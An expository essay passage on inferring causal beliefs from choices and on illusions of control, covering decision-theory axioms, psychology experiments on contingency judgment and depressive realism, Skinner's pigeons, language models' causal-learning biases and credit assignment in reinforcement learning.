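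The model is not always unique. Suppose neither sister cares how warm the kitchen is, and its warmth affects nothing else. Then no ranking of interventions can reveal whether they think making tea warms it. Halpern and Piermont show that the ranking determines a single set of equations, for the settings the agent considers possible, exactly when the ranking satisfies a stronger version of definiteness, in which the value x is always unique.

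Even then, only the equations are unique. The utility can depend on the external factors, so an analyst can make one setting of those factors twice as probable relative to the others, halve every utility within it, and get the same ranking. If Ann is unsure whether tea works, the analyst has to count "tea works" as an external factor, because under model uniqueness she cannot doubt the equations. Her choices then do not reveal how sure she is that it works, unless the analyst assumes that she wants the same things to the same degree whether or not it does.

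The theorem also requires a great deal of evidence. Three yes-or-no variables allow 27 plain interventions, because each variable can be set to yes, set to no or left alone. With one external factor, the model has 16 complete descriptions, and a plan can prescribe any of the 27 interventions for each, so there are about 8 × 10²² plans. Many involve interventions that nobody can carry out, such as setting Recovery to 1, and asking Ann to rank those plans is closer to asking for her opinion than to watching her choose.

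Interventions with side effects, such as forcing a drug on a patient who has religious objections to it, raise a subtler difficulty. Heckerman and Shachter point out that we already need to know what causes what to tell whether an intervention has such effects. For example, an analyst who offers Ann a day at home has to know whether she thinks an angry employer will slow her recovery. The analyst must therefore know some of her causal beliefs before inferring the others from her choices.

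### Bets, prescriptions and short descriptions

Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, starts from different evidence. The agent chooses an intervention and then a bet on the variables that the intervention doesn't set. His example is an econometrician, Alex, who bets on whether a Mr Kane will earn more than $100,000 a year. She might take one side after observing that he chose to go to college, and the other after forcing him to go. In Schenone's definition, Alex treats education as a cause of earnings if her beliefs about earnings change when she imposes a different level of education and holds everything else except earnings fixed. His axioms yield a unique causal graph and the agent's beliefs after each intervention, but not the structural equations that Halpern and Piermont recover. Schenone offers the axioms as rules for econometric models and leaves aside whether people obey them.

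Most agents control only one or two variables, so Ellis and Thysen (2022) suppose in *Subjective Causality in Choice* that the analyst sees only how often an agent takes each available action after studying various sets of data. They imagine a doctor considering an Alzheimer's drug that reduces brain plaque. In her data on 80 patients, 50 per cent of those without plaque are healthy, compared with 40 per cent of those with it. But among patients with tangles (another sign of the disease), the figures are 20 per cent without plaque and 30 per cent with it, and among those without tangles they are 60 and 70 per cent. A doctor who thinks that plaque causes tangles will compare the overall rates and prescribe the drug, whereas one who thinks that tangles cause plaque will compare patients within each tangle group and decide against it.

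Given enough choices of this kind, Ellis and Thysen can identify which common causes the agent adjusts for, and the shortest causal chains that she believes lead from her action, or from those common causes, to the outcome. They cannot identify longer chains that add nothing to her predictions. Their result assumes that she fits her model to the data without error. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, this assumption makes the result hard to apply to real people, and the methods of Schenone and of Halpern and Piermont are hard to apply because they require an impractical number of choices.

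Alexander and Gilboa (2023) start from observations rather than choices. They treat a perceived causal relationship as one that reduces the Kolmogorov complexity of the observations, which is the length of the shortest program that reproduces them. This could explain why a person finds a causal story attractive, but Ellis and Thysen note that Alexander and Gilboa do not explicitly connect it to choice.

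### What an agent intends to cause

If choices express causal beliefs, they should also show which effects an agent is acting to bring about. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he could have the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knows that the fire will destroy it.

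The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π′:

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with the intended outcomes fixed as they would be under π].

Both expectations come from the agent's own causal model. The definition fixes outcomes only in particular settings of the external factors, and it requires the sets of outcomes and settings to be as small as possible. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model. If the outcome in some setting were the same whichever policy the agent chose, fixing it there would make no difference, so the set of settings could be smaller, which the definition rules out.

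An agent therefore cannot intend an effect that is missing from its model. The governor who paid for dead cobras did not intend people to breed them. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to cause it this way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. An agent can also act on a causal link that exists only in its model. Ann drinks tea intending to recover, even if Beth is right and the tea does nothing.

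Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test, which checks whether the agent changes its policy when somebody fixes the outcome in the real environment. They apply it to a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally sits at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not sufficient reason for its behaviour. The two versions provably give the same result if the agent chooses optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only when it strictly gains by doing so. But an agent that acts on a false causal link will not always choose optimally, so the proof does not apply to Ann.

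Bob's case also shows that choices don't always reveal causal beliefs. If he doesn't care about Alice's car, he will light the fire whether or not he realises that it will destroy the car. The obvious way to find out whether he foresaw this is to ask him.

### When reports and choices disagree

Asking people does not always help either. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants interacted with three variables for 100 rounds. The experimenters then asked them to estimate numerically what each intervention would do and to draw the causal relations with arrows. The estimates predicted participants' choices well, but the drawings predicted neither the choices nor the estimates. Participants may have interpreted the arrows differently from the experimenters.

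Sometimes an agent answers a question clearly and correctly but still acts against its answer. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a language model, in a simple maze drawn in text. The model had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole maze, wrote out its reasoning and moved up, down, left or right. A move into a wall left it where it was. The researchers also asked the model questions about the same maze, such as whether there was a wall immediately to the left and whether a move left would hit it. They examined three decisions in which the model had walked into a wall, and in all three it correctly reported that the direction it had chosen was blocked.

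On the strictest version of the choice account, the model either did not believe at that moment that the wall would stop it or had no objection to staying where it was. Neither explanation fits its other answers and its task. It may instead have used the information about the wall when answering but not when moving. Okcu and colleagues asked the questions in separate runs of the model, and note that a question may elicit information that the model did not use in the original decision.

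Their other measurements suggest that the model's reports and moves are only loosely connected. They interrupted its reasoning at many points to see which move it currently favoured, and in some runs they also tracked six of its reports about the maze. The favoured move changed 682 times in those runs, but a report changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. The wording of the reasoning had far more influence on the move. When the researchers added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model usually switched to it, and it did so in 62.5 per cent of cases even when it had given its eventual move a probability of at least 95 per cent.

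Three collisions are too few to show that the model lacks the causal belief. Someone who has just moved house may similarly reach to the wrong side of the door for the light switch, even though she could say at once where it is. We would normally say that she knows where the switch is but failed to use that knowledge. We can say the same of the model if it usually avoids walls and answers correctly. But then we can't assume that each choice reveals what the agent believes, because we are using its answers and its other moves to decide which choices count as slips.

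Repeating the same decision would help distinguish slips from consistent behavior. If the model walked into the wall twice in a hundred attempts, it would be reasonable to call those moves slips. But if it did so ninety times while still reporting that the way was blocked, and had nothing to gain by standing still, no single causal model would explain both its answers and its moves, and its answers would be a poor guide to what it would do next.

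## Judging an effect from how often action and outcome occur together

An agent can learn what an action causes by taking it on some occasions, holding back on others, and comparing how often the outcome occurs. In psychological studies, people usually judge an action's effect to be stronger when the action changes the outcome's frequency more, but under some conditions most people also perceive an effect when the action has none.

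### Contingency and causal power

The woman's 100 colds at home make a simple test case, because she rested during all of them.

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | 64 (*a*) | 16 (*b*) |
| No tea | 16 (*c*) | 4 (*d*) |

If A stands for the action and O for the outcome, the contingency is

ΔP = P(O | A) − P(O | not A) = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d).

Here ΔP is 64/80 − 16/20 = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. We can read it as the action's average effect if the occasions with and without the action are alike in everything else that affects the outcome.

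Even then, ΔP can be a misleading measure of how well an action works. A tea that raised the recovery rate from 90 to 100 per cent would have a ΔP of 0.1, and so would a tea that raised it from 0 to 10 per cent. But one of them would cure every cold that needed curing, and the other only one in ten. In 1997 the psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed a measure that allows for this, which she called causal power:

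power = ΔP / (1 − P(O | not A)).

This gives 0.1/0.1 = 1 for the tea that cures every remaining cold and 0.1/1 = 0.1 for the other.

To derive the formula, let *r* be the probability that a cold clears up quickly without tea, and *q* the probability that tea is enough to clear it up. A cold treated with tea drags on only if both fail. If they work independently of each other, then

1 − P(O | A) = (1 − r)(1 − q).

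Since *r* is P(O | not A), solving for *q* gives Cheng's formula. The derivation assumes that tea never prevents a recovery, that it works independently of whatever else produces one, and that those other causes are equally common with and without tea. If every cold clears up without tea, the formula divides by zero. It should be undefined in this case, because nobody can observe whether tea cures colds when they would all clear up anyway. For an action that prevents the outcome, Cheng instead divides −ΔP by P(O | not A).

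The choice between the two measures matters little when the outcome is equally common with and without the supposed cause. Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013) point out in *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* that most proposed measures agree in this case. Psychologists therefore often use this case to test for a causal illusion, the belief that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated. If the supposed cause is the person's own action, they usually call it an illusion of control.

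### When the agent acts in response to events

Outside the laboratory, people act for reasons, so the occasions when they act often differ in other ways from the occasions when they don't. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described experienced flight instructors who had noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for a very smooth landing and better after harsh criticism for a rough one. The instructors concluded that criticism works and praise does harm.

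They had overlooked regression to the mean. An exceptionally rough landing is usually due partly to bad luck, and the trainee probably won't be as unlucky next time. So the next landing will probably be better whatever the instructor says.

Suppose a trainee's landings are equally likely to be poor, fair or good, regardless of how the last one went, and nothing the instructor says has any effect. The instructor shouts after every poor landing and at no other time. The next landing is better with probability 2/3 after a poor landing, 1/3 after a fair one and zero after a good one, so landings without shouting are followed by an improvement 1/6 of the time. The contingency between shouting and improvement is therefore 2/3 − 1/6 = 0.5, although the actual effect is zero. If the instructor also praises every good landing, and only those, the same calculation gives a contingency of 0 − 1/2 = −0.5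 between praise and improvement, so praise looks harmful although it also has no effect.

The causal graph is Shouting ← Last landing → Improvement, which has the same shape as the graph for tea and rest. To correct his mistake, the instructor would need to compare poor landings after which he shouted with poor landings after which he kept quiet. He always shouts after a poor landing, so he has no landings of the second kind. He would have to keep quiet after some poor landings, ideally chosen by coin toss.

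Acting in response to events can also hide a real effect. A homeowner who turns up the heating just enough to offset each drop in outdoor temperature will find the house equally warm whether the heating is high or low. If she judged by the contingency, she would conclude that the heating has no effect.

### A lottery ticket and a light

The psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the term "illusion of control" in 1975. In one of her experiments, office workers paid a dollar each for lottery tickets that all had the same chance of winning. Some workers chose their own tickets, and the seller handed tickets to the others. When asked later how much they would sell their tickets for, the workers who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

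This is indirect evidence of a perceived link. A worker might ask for more because he liked the ticket he had picked, or because he would regret selling it if it won, even if he didn't think his choice had improved the odds.

Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked people directly about control in experiments published in 1979. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* (Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, 2012) describes the set-up. On each trial, a student decided whether to press a button and then saw whether a light came on. At the end, the student rated how much control pressing the button had given them over the light. In one experiment, the light came on in either 25 or 75 per cent of trials, whether or not the student pressed. Students who were not depressed claimed a good deal of control when the light came on often. Mildly depressed students judged their control more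 accurately, a difference psychologists named "depressive realism".

### Frequent outcomes and frequent actions

Later experiments have confirmed that a useless action seems more effective when the outcome is common. García-Arch, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2024), in *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions*, report a study in which participants saw 48 cases. The outcome occurred in 27 of the 36 cases with a possible cause and in 9 of the 12 without it, a rate of 75 per cent either way. Only 3 per cent of participants rated the relationship zero out of 100, while 87 per cent rated it 50 or more.

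A useless action also seems more effective to people who take it more often. Orgaz, Estévez and Matute (2013), in *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control*, asked people to imagine that they were doctors with an experimental medicine. For each of 100 fictitious patients, they decided whether to give the medicine and then learned whether the patient recovered. The recovery rate was 80 per cent with or without the medicine. Participants who treated more patients tended to think the medicine was more effective (a correlation of 0.42).

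A simple rule of thumb would produce both effects. Suppose that the woman counts the cases that fit the idea that tea works (tea with recovery, and no tea with no recovery) and subtracts those that do not. In her 100 colds at home this gives 64 + 4 − 16 − 16 = 36, so tea seems to work. If she had drunk tea with only half of those colds, the four cells would have held 40, 10, 40 and 10 cases, and the rule would have given zero. It would also have given zero if she had drunk tea with 80 colds but recovered from only half of them. In general, when action and outcome are unrelated, the rule gives

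(2P(A) − 1) × (2P(O) − 1)

as a share of all cases, which is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for her record. People do not follow this rule exactly. It treats all four cells as equally important, whereas Yarritu and Matute (2015), in *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior*, report that people typically give most weight to cell *a*, then *b*, then *c*, and least to *d*. Coincidences of action and outcome therefore count for more than they should, and somebody who acts often in a world where the outcome is common will see a great many of them. (B. F. Skinner had explained the odd habits of some of his pigeons by accidental coincidences with food.)

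People's expectations affect how often they act, and so which cases they see. Yarritu and Matute told half of their participants that eight out of ten earlier patients had recovered with a medicine, and the other half that eight out of ten had recovered without it. The medicine was useless. When participants could decide whom to treat, their expectations affected their final judgments by changing how many patients they treated. When the experimenters decided which patients received the medicine, the number of treated patients affected judgments, but the expectations had no significant effect.

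Acting nearly all the time causes a further problem, even for someone who calculates ΔP perfectly. If a fraction *p* of colds clear up quickly with or without tea, then the ΔP she observes will differ from zero by chance, with a standard deviation of

√[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)],

where n₁ is the number of colds with tea and n₀ the number without. For 100 colds and *p* = 0.8, this is 0.08 if she drinks tea with half of them and 0.10 if she drinks it with 80. If she drinks it with 99, it is 0.40, and her verdict depends on a single cold. She has a 20 per cent chance of recovering slowly from that one, in which case tea will seem to raise her recovery rate by about 80 percentage points. If she drinks tea every time, cells *c* and *d* are empty and she cannot calculate ΔP at all, so a false belief about the tea can survive any number of colds.

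### Are depressed people more realistic?

Blanco and colleagues suspected that depressed people judge their control more accurately because they act less. They gave 49 psychology students a questionnaire about depressive symptoms, then a task in which a flash appeared on a screen 50 times. Each time it stopped, students could press the space bar to try to bring it back. The researchers told them that the flash would return after one second if they succeeded and after five seconds if they failed. In fact, the sequence was fixed in advance, with 38 short waits and 12 long ones.

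Students with more depressive symptoms pressed less often and claimed somewhat less control, although the link with control was borderline significant. Once the researchers adjusted for how often each student pressed, symptoms barely predicted the ratings. This suggests the causal graph Mood → Pressing → Perceived control. To test it, the researchers intervened on pressing in another study by giving two groups different instructions. One group pressed on 48 per cent of trials and the other on 65 per cent. Symptoms then no longer predicted the control participants claimed, as the graph implies.

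Another explanation is that some students may count the gaps between trials as occasions when they did not press the button. During a gap, nobody can press it and the light never comes on. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* reports that Msetfi and colleagues found depressive realism only when the gaps were long and the light came on often. Suppose a student presses on 20 trials and holds back on 20, and the light comes on in 15 of each. The contingency is zero. But if she also counts 20 gaps, the light came on in only 15 of the 40 occasions without a press, and the contingency is 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375. The paper notes that, by this count, the students who were not depressed were right to claim some control.

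It is also doubtful how much depressive realism there is to explain. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) ran a preregistered replication of one of the 1979 experiments with 246 online workers and 134 students, and did not find depressive realism. According to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*, people with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control in one sample, and symptoms predicted no particular bias in the other. A critic quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* objected that the team had repeated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the least robust findings, and that depressive realism occurs only under certain conditions.

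The objection is fair, but other evidence also points to a small effect at most. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* cites a 2012 review by Moore and Fresco that pooled earlier studies and found an average difference of 0.07 standard deviations. In *Depressive realism and clinical depression*, patients with major depression were more negative than other people, not more realistic. When they seemed more accurate, it was largely because they had applied the wrong rule to less accurate information.

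### Self-flattery or a reasonable reading of the evidence?

Social and clinical psychologists have often explained the illusion of control as a way to protect self-esteem. On this view, people believe they bring about good things because they like to think so. Orgaz and colleagues object that the illusion also occurs when nobody's self-esteem is at stake. People develop it when they ask somebody else to roll dice for them, and even when they hear that a stranger took a fake medicine and felt better.

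Their experiment also counts against self-flattery as a full explanation. Of the 100 participants, 49 were in treatment for pathological gambling. On average, they rated the useless medicine at 71 out of 100, while the other participants rated it at 57. The two groups had treated about the same share of patients (63 and 60 per cent) and seen much the same evidence, and the medicine had nothing to do with gambling, so the gamblers seem to have interpreted the evidence differently.

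Many psychologists think instead that people weigh the evidence badly. If 80 per cent of colds cleared up quickly with or without the tea, somebody who gave the recovery rate without it only half the weight of the rate with it would credit the tea with 80 − 40 = 40 percentage points. If only 20 per cent cleared up quickly either way, the same person would credit it with 20 − 10 = 10. This would explain why common outcomes produce stronger illusions.

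However, giving extra weight to coincidences can be reasonable. *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion* (Blanco and Matute, 2019) describes an analysis by McKenzie and Mikkelsen showing that coincidences are especially informative when both the cause and the outcome are rare. If each occurs on one day in ten and they are unrelated, they will coincide on only one day in a hundred and both be absent on 81, so a run of coincidences would be hard to attribute to chance. But if the woman drinks tea with 80 per cent of her colds and recovers quickly from 80 per cent, the two will coincide in 64 per cent of colds even if tea is useless. A person who had learned to trust coincidences between rare events would be misled here.

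People may also be able to tell that an action has no effect and still be too ready to report one. Signal detection theory separates how well a person distinguishes cases with a causal link from cases without one from how much evidence the person requires before reporting a link. *When is a causal illusion an illusion?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2024) reviews earlier studies in which making the outcome more frequent reduced the evidence people required but did not affect their ability to tell the two kinds of case apart.

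In one experiment, 371 students clicked on a yellow circle and then gained ten points, lost ten points or saw no change. Half of the time, the next click after a delay of one to three seconds produced the result. The rest of the time, the result came at the end of the delay whether or not the student clicked. Students then chose between circles meaning "I did it" and "I didn't do it", and won or lost points depending on whether they were right. By the second half of the session, they were right about 80 per cent of the time, about as often as pigeons in a similar experiment by Peter Killeen. They leaned towards "I did it", especially after gaining points. Their ability to tell whether they had caused the result did not differ significantly between gains and losses, so the stronger leaning after gains seems to reflect a lower threshold for choosing "I did it".

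### Chance matches between hand and dot

In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, Yon, Bunce and Press (2020) argue that people may fall for the illusion of control because they are good at noticing connections between what they do and what they see. Unrelated events sometimes match a person's actions by chance, and someone who is sensitive to real matches will notice the chance matches too.

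Forty-eight adults each completed 300 trials. They moved one hand in an anticlockwise circle while a motion tracker recorded it and special glasses hid it from view. A dot on a screen also moved in a circle for two seconds. On half of the trials the dot followed the hand, and on the others the computer replayed a movement from an earlier trial. Participants knew that both kinds were equally likely, and after each trial they judged whether they had controlled the dot. They claimed control on 88 per cent of the trials when they had it and on 36 per cent of the trials when they did not. Their average score on *c*, a measure of bias that is negative for people who lean towards claiming control, was −0.71.

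On the replayed trials, the dot matched the hand more closely at some times than at others, and participants were more likely to falsely claim control when the match was closer. To test whether this sensitivity alone could produce the bias, Yon and colleagues fitted a curve to each participant's answers that gave the probability of claiming control for any degree of match. They then randomly paired the participant's recorded hand movements with dot movements and used the curve to simulate answers. The simulated answers also leaned towards claiming control, but their average *c* was only −0.22, less than a third of the real bias, so the simulation leaves most of the bias unexplained.

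A further analysis is more favourable to their view. It modelled each decision as evidence building up until the participant was ready to answer. In one version, only the match between hand and dot determined how the evidence built up on the replayed trials. The other version also allowed participants to start out closer to answering "I did it". The simpler version accounted for 66.5 per cent of the variation in bias between participants, and adding the other version's predictions raised this only to 66.9 per cent. However, the comparison is about why some people were more biased than others, so it could miss a leaning that everybody shared.

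Yon and colleagues present their results as proof that the illusion can arise in this way, but leave open whether it always does. They point out that chance matches may not explain why people in classic experiments were confident of winning a card game before they had seen any outcome.

Their hypothesis helps explain why mistakes about control tend to go in one direction. The dot's movement nearly always matches the hand's when the hand controls it, but sometimes matches even when the hand doesn't. Even someone who made as few mistakes as possible would therefore tend to claim control falsely more often than deny it falsely. Similarly, in the experiment with the yellow circle, a result produced by a click always followed the click at once, but any other result could also do so by accident. The students clicked about twice a second, and those who clicked on more of the trials where clicking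 had no effect were more often wrong about those trials.

Some of what Gomes-Ng and colleagues measured as bias may therefore reflect coincidences that would have misled anyone. They could not check this because their data did not let them analyse the time between clicks and results. But coincidences of timing do not explain why students claimed more credit for gains than for losses, since they clicked at similar rates in both cases. Self-flattery might explain the difference, if it leads people to require less evidence before they take credit for something good.

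### Learning to hold back

If people see false links partly because they act too often, teaching them to act less often should help. Barberia and colleagues tried this in a workshop of about 80 minutes with 60 secondary school students, most of them around 14 or 15 years old.

The researchers first attached a small bar of ordinary ferrite to each student's wrist and falsely said, with plenty of scientific jargon, that it improved physical and mental performance. The students solved mazes and other puzzles while wearing it but never tried them without it. They then did exercises for strength and balance, first without the bar and then with it, so any improvement could have come from practice. Afterwards the researchers explained that testing a supposed cause requires comparing what happens with and without it while keeping everything else the same. The students discussed what had been wrong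 with the tests, and only then learned that the bar did nothing.

Half of the students judged two fictitious medicines before the workshop, and the other half judged them after. For each medicine, they saw 40 patients and decided whom to treat. One medicine was useless, and 75 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. Students who judged it before the workshop gave it to 75 per cent of their patients and rated its effectiveness at 62 out of 100. Those who judged it after the workshop gave it to 56 per cent and rated it at 31.

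The other medicine raised the recovery rate from 12.5 to 75 per cent, and the two groups rated it almost the same, at 70 without training and 72 with it. The training had therefore not simply made students sceptical of everything. Both ratings were close to the medicine's causal power on Cheng's measure, which is 0.625/0.875, or 0.71. A statistical analysis suggested that the trained students judged the useless medicine more accurately partly because they withheld it more often and partly because they made better use of what they saw. They took the test straight after the workshop, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts.

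People can also learn how common the outcome is before they start to act. Blanco and Matute asked 65 internet users to imagine being scientists who studied alien eggs, some of which carried a useful mutation. One group first saw 20 untreated eggs, 14 of which produced mutants. Everyone was then given 50 eggs and could test a chemical on as many as they liked. Treated and untreated eggs both produced mutants 70 per cent of the time. The group that had first seen the 20 untreated eggs rated the chemical's effectiveness at 33 on average, compared with 51 for the other group.

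More experience of the same kind may not be enough to correct a mistaken judgment. García-Arch and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants saw 288 patients in six blocks of 48 and rated a drug. The drug was useless, but most patients received it and most recovered. One group rated it only at the end, and its ratings were about as high as those a second group gave after the first block. The second group rated the drug after every block and lowered its ratings slightly over time. Each time, its members had to estimate how many patients would recover with the drug and how many without it, and the original researchers suggested that these questions taught them to compare the two.

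The average rating fell slightly because about 41 per cent of the people in this group steadily lowered their ratings, while the other 59 per cent did not change theirs. In a later study, participants first watched cases and then decided when to introduce the possible cause. Those who had corrected their illusion while watching later withheld the cause more often, so they saw more of the cases without it that they needed for comparison.

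### The same judgment by language models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, adapted the medical task for three language models from 2024: GPT-4o-Mini, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Pro. Later models might perform differently. The researchers generated 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients in which recovery was equally common with and without treatment, and asked each model to rate the treatment's effectiveness.

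The average ratings were 76 for GPT-4o-Mini, 41 for Claude-3.5-Sonnet and 33 for Gemini-1.5-Pro. The correct answer was zero, which GPT-4o-Mini never gave, Claude-3.5-Sonnet gave 4.6 per cent of the time and Gemini-1.5-Pro 20.5 per cent. Some of the lists concerned real treatments, such as paracetamol for fever, which a model might rate highly because of what it had learned in training. But the ratings were no lower for made-up treatments and diseases.

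It is less clear that the models had anything like the human illusion. Carro and colleagues did not give the task to people, and they acknowledge that the models may avoid the ends of a rating scale. They also included no effective treatments, so a model that gave middling ratings to every treatment, effective or not, would get the same results on these lists as one that mistook coincidences for effects. Barberia and colleagues had ruled out a similar problem with their students by including an effective medicine.

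The models also did not choose which patients received the treatment. Researchers would have to let a model choose in order to find out whether it, like many people, would leave too few patients untreated for comparison.

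## Deciding which earlier action deserves the credit

In an experiment on the effect of a medicine or a button, people know which action to judge. Outside the laboratory, an outcome usually follows many actions. By the time the woman recovers from a cold, she may have drunk tea, slept late, cancelled a dinner, taken a vitamin tablet and done six other things. Any of 1,023 combinations of these ten actions could have made the difference, and their order does not tell her which. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky described this problem in 1961, and researchers now call it the credit assignment problem. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that feedback on decisions often comes late and gives little insight into which actions caused it.

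An agent could credit whatever it did last. This rule takes almost no memory and often works, since many effects come soon after their causes. The best-known example of how this rule might go wrong is an experiment with pigeons, although psychologists have since disputed what the pigeons learned.

### Pigeons fed by a clock

B. F. Skinner, in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), put hungry pigeons in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock gave them five seconds' access to food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed a habit so distinct that two observers could agree on every instance. One turned anticlockwise around the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

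Skinner thought that each bird happened to be doing something when the food appeared and so did it more often afterwards. This made the bird more likely to be doing the same thing when the food next appeared. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this as a positive feedback loop.

Suppose a pigeon divides its time equally among five activities, each with a weight of 1, and each delivery of food adds 1 to the weight of whatever the bird is doing. After one delivery, that activity has a weight of 2 out of a total of 6 and takes up 33 per cent of the bird's time, while each of the others takes up 17 per cent. If it coincides with food again, its share rises to 3 out of 7, or 43 per cent. Different birds will come to favour different activities, although none of the activities affects the delivery of food.

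Skinner wrote that the bird acts "as if there were a causal relation" between its behaviour and the food. One pigeon hopped from side to side. After he switched off the clock that delivered the food, it made more than 10,000 hops before it nearly stopped. The hopping returned when the free food resumed. He switched off the clock again until the hopping stopped, but this time, when the food resumed, the bird began walking about the cage and never hopped again. We would expect such a change if the habit had started by accident.

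Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and also recorded when each behaviour occurred within the interval. Four pigeons received free food every 12 seconds in some sessions and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in others. After weeks of daily sessions, their behaviour fell into two classes. Soon after eating, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings, pecked the floor or moved along the wall, and these "interim activities" varied from bird to bird. Later in the interval they switched to a "terminal response", which usually continued until the food came. When food came every 12 seconds, the terminal response of all four birds was pecking at the wall that held the food opening.

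Accidental coincidences with food do not easily explain either the interim activities or the terminal response. The interim activities rarely coincided with food, so food should not have strengthened them. If the terminal response had begun by accident, it should have differed between birds. One pigeon had first received food at irregular intervals, and its terminal response was to put its head in the food opening. On the regular schedule, it came to do this earlier in the interval and to peck just before the food, even though the old response had coincided with food many times. The pattern was also much the same when the birds had to peck to get food.

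Staddon and Simmelhag compare the pecking to Pavlovian conditioning, in which a dog salivates at a signal for food although salivating does not bring the food. They cite a 1969 experiment by Williams and Williams in which pigeons kept pecking a lighted key even though each peck turned off the light and kept them from getting the food. Those pigeons were evidently not pecking to get food, so pecking before food is poor evidence that a pigeon perceives a link between the two.

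However, this account does not easily explain the bird that hopped, because it kept hopping until the food arrived and its terminal response was not pecking. In his later book *Upon Further Reflection*, Skinner stood by his original observation and wrote that he had repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration, and that he could not predict what form the rituals would take. Accidental reinforcement may explain some of these rituals, but an observer cannot tell which ones just by seeing a bird repeat a useless action.

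### Returns, errors and advantages

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how a program can learn from rewards. At each step the program, or agent, is in some state, takes an action and may receive a reward. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. The agent tries to find a policy that makes its expected return as large as possible, where the return from step t is

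G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action *a* first and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage of an action is the difference between them:

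A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

An agent that does not yet know these quantities can estimate them from experience. After each step it calculates the temporal-difference error,

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

which is positive if the step turned out better than the agent's estimates led it to expect. The agent raises or lowers its estimate of V(s_t) accordingly, and can use the same number to grade the action it has just taken.

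Suppose a cold lasts from Monday to Friday. On Monday the woman either stays in bed or goes to work, each half the time. From Tuesday to Friday she drinks tea on some evenings. If she stayed in bed on Monday, she is well on Friday evening and receives a reward of 1. Otherwise she is still ill and receives nothing. The tea makes no difference. The table shows how three methods would grade her actions in a week when she stayed in bed on Monday and then drank tea every evening, with γ = 0.9.

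| | Mon (bed) | Tue (tea) | Wed (tea) | Thu (tea) | Fri (tea) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted return | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Temporal-difference error, first recovery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Advantage | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she credits each action with the discounted return that followed it, Friday's tea gets the most credit and Monday's rest the least. The four cups of tea get 84 per cent of the total, although they had no effect.

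Temporal-difference learning starts out even worse. If all her estimates start at zero, the only surprise comes on Friday, so Friday's tea gets all the credit. Her estimate for a Friday that follows a Monday in bed then rises. If she replaces each old estimate completely with the new one, Thursday's tea gets the credit at the second recovery, Wednesday's at the third, and Monday's rest gets some at the fifth. This works only if she can still tell on Friday whether she rested on Monday.

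Once the estimates are correct, the temporal-difference error in this example equals the advantage. Resting on Monday has a return of 0.66 and going to work has a return of zero, so resting gets 0.33 more than their average. A cup of tea on Wednesday gets nothing, because the return from Wednesday would have been the same without it. Discounting reduces the credit for Monday's rest, but it does not give an advantage to actions that have no effect. Such actions receive credit when the agent treats the return that follows an action as the action's effect, or while its estimates are still wrong.

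### Skill, luck and a choice of branch

The advantage depends on what the agent will do later, which can hide the importance of an early choice. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) illustrates this with a task in which the first action picks one of two branches. On the "skill" branch, one final action always earns a reward of 1 and the other always earns 0. On the "luck" branch, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the final action is.

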